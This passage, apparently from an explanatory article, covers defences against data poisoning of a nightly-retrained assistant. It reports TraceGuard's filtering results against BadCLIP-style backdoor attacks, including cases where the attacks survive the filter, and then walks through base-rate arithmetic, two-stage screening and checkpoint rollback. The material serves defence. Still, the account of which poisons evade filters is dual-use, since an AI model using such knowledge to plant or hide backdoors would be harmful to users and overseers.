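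### Attacks that survive a good filter

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for poisons in datasets of images paired with text. Poisons are examples that an attacker plants to teach a model a chosen mistake. The researchers reasoned that a few poisons must push the model in the same direction to have an effect, so they should share patterns, such as repeated phrases or similar text attached to very different images. TraceGuard finds these patterns with existing image and text encoders, so it can filter the data before training without computing the model's gradients.

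Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean examples. To check that the benefit didn't come from simply training on less data, Li and colleagues compared it with removing equal numbers of examples in other ways. These are the average attack success rates over three training runs:

| Examples removed | BadCLIP attack | BadCLIP++ attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.19% | 88.67% |
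| Random, same number | 57.51% | 88.80% |
| Chosen by similarity and density, same number | 61.95% | 87.87% |
| Chosen by TraceGuard | 0.06% | 4.20% |
| All poisons | 0.06% | 5.60% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of examples mattered. But removing most of the poisons didn't always stop the attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the poisons in the ToxicTextCLIP attack. In a separate control run, removing only the detected poisons left enough behind for the attack to succeed 78.98% of the time, while removing every poison lowered the rate to 1.55%.

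TraceGuard also missed the BadCLIP++ poisons at every tested rate below 5% of the data, and removed 5–20% of datasets that contained no poison. A single false conversation would be even harder to find this way because it shares no pattern with other poisons.

### Ten harmful examples in 100,000

Even an accurate screen raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose ten nights bring 100,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful. A screen that catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would produce:

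- 10 × 0.9 = 9 correct flags
- 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false flags

Only 9 of the 1,009 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the screen could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 11,000. On a balanced dataset, where half the examples are harmful, nearly 99% of the same screen's flags would be correct.

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged conversation. Rejecting all 1,009 loses only 1% of the data. This is worthwhile if including one harmful conversation does more damage than losing about 111 harmless ones, the number of false flags for each correct one. That may well be true for medical advice. But the losses won't fall evenly across topics, and the assistant could lose most of its correct warnings about the two medicines. If a person reviews every flagged conversation instead, the work takes about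 34 hours at two minutes each.

A second test can reduce that work. The operator could screen everything with a learned predictor or persona vectors, then run a trial update on each flagged conversation, much as Reject on Negative Impact did for emails. Suppose the trial catches 90% of the harmful conversations it sees and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share harmful |
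|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first pass | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged again by the trial update | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |

A person could read the remaining 58 conversations in about two hours. Measuring all 200 probe prompts in every trial would take several nights of compute, so the operator could first run only the four medicine prompts on every flagged conversation, then run the full set on those that still look suspicious.

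The first pass needs a loose threshold, because any harmful conversation it misses never reaches the later tests. Catching 99% of harmful conversations while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest would raise the expected number found by the end from 8.1 to 8.9, but would require about 5,000 trials. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If a correct warning resembles the false claim so closely that both tests wrongly flag it, the second test will remove fewer false flags than the table shows.

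### Keeping a checkpoint to return to

Screening conversations one at a time can miss harm that builds up across many of them. The operator can check for this by training a copy of the assistant on all the accepted conversations and testing it before users see it. This takes little extra compute, since the night's training has to happen anyway. Matlin and colleagues recommend a limited trial of this kind before a larger run. They would judge the result on several measures, including safety and general ability, and a gain on one would not make up for an unacceptable loss on another.

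If the copy fails, the operator can keep serving Sunday's checkpoint and look for the cause. If it passes but a problem appears a week later, the operator can write new probe prompts for it and run them on each night's checkpoint to find when the behaviour changed. The operator can then return to the last good checkpoint and retrain without the suspect conversations. This requires saving the optimizer state, data order and random seeds as well as the parameters. For a two-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, two weeks of nightly checkpoints would take about 340 gigabytes.

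Returning to a checkpoint works even if no attribution method can identify the responsible conversation, but it discards everything useful the assistant has learned since. Retraining on the later conversations would restore much of that. Some of them may contain the bad advice or users' replies to it, so the operator should first screen them with the new probe prompts.
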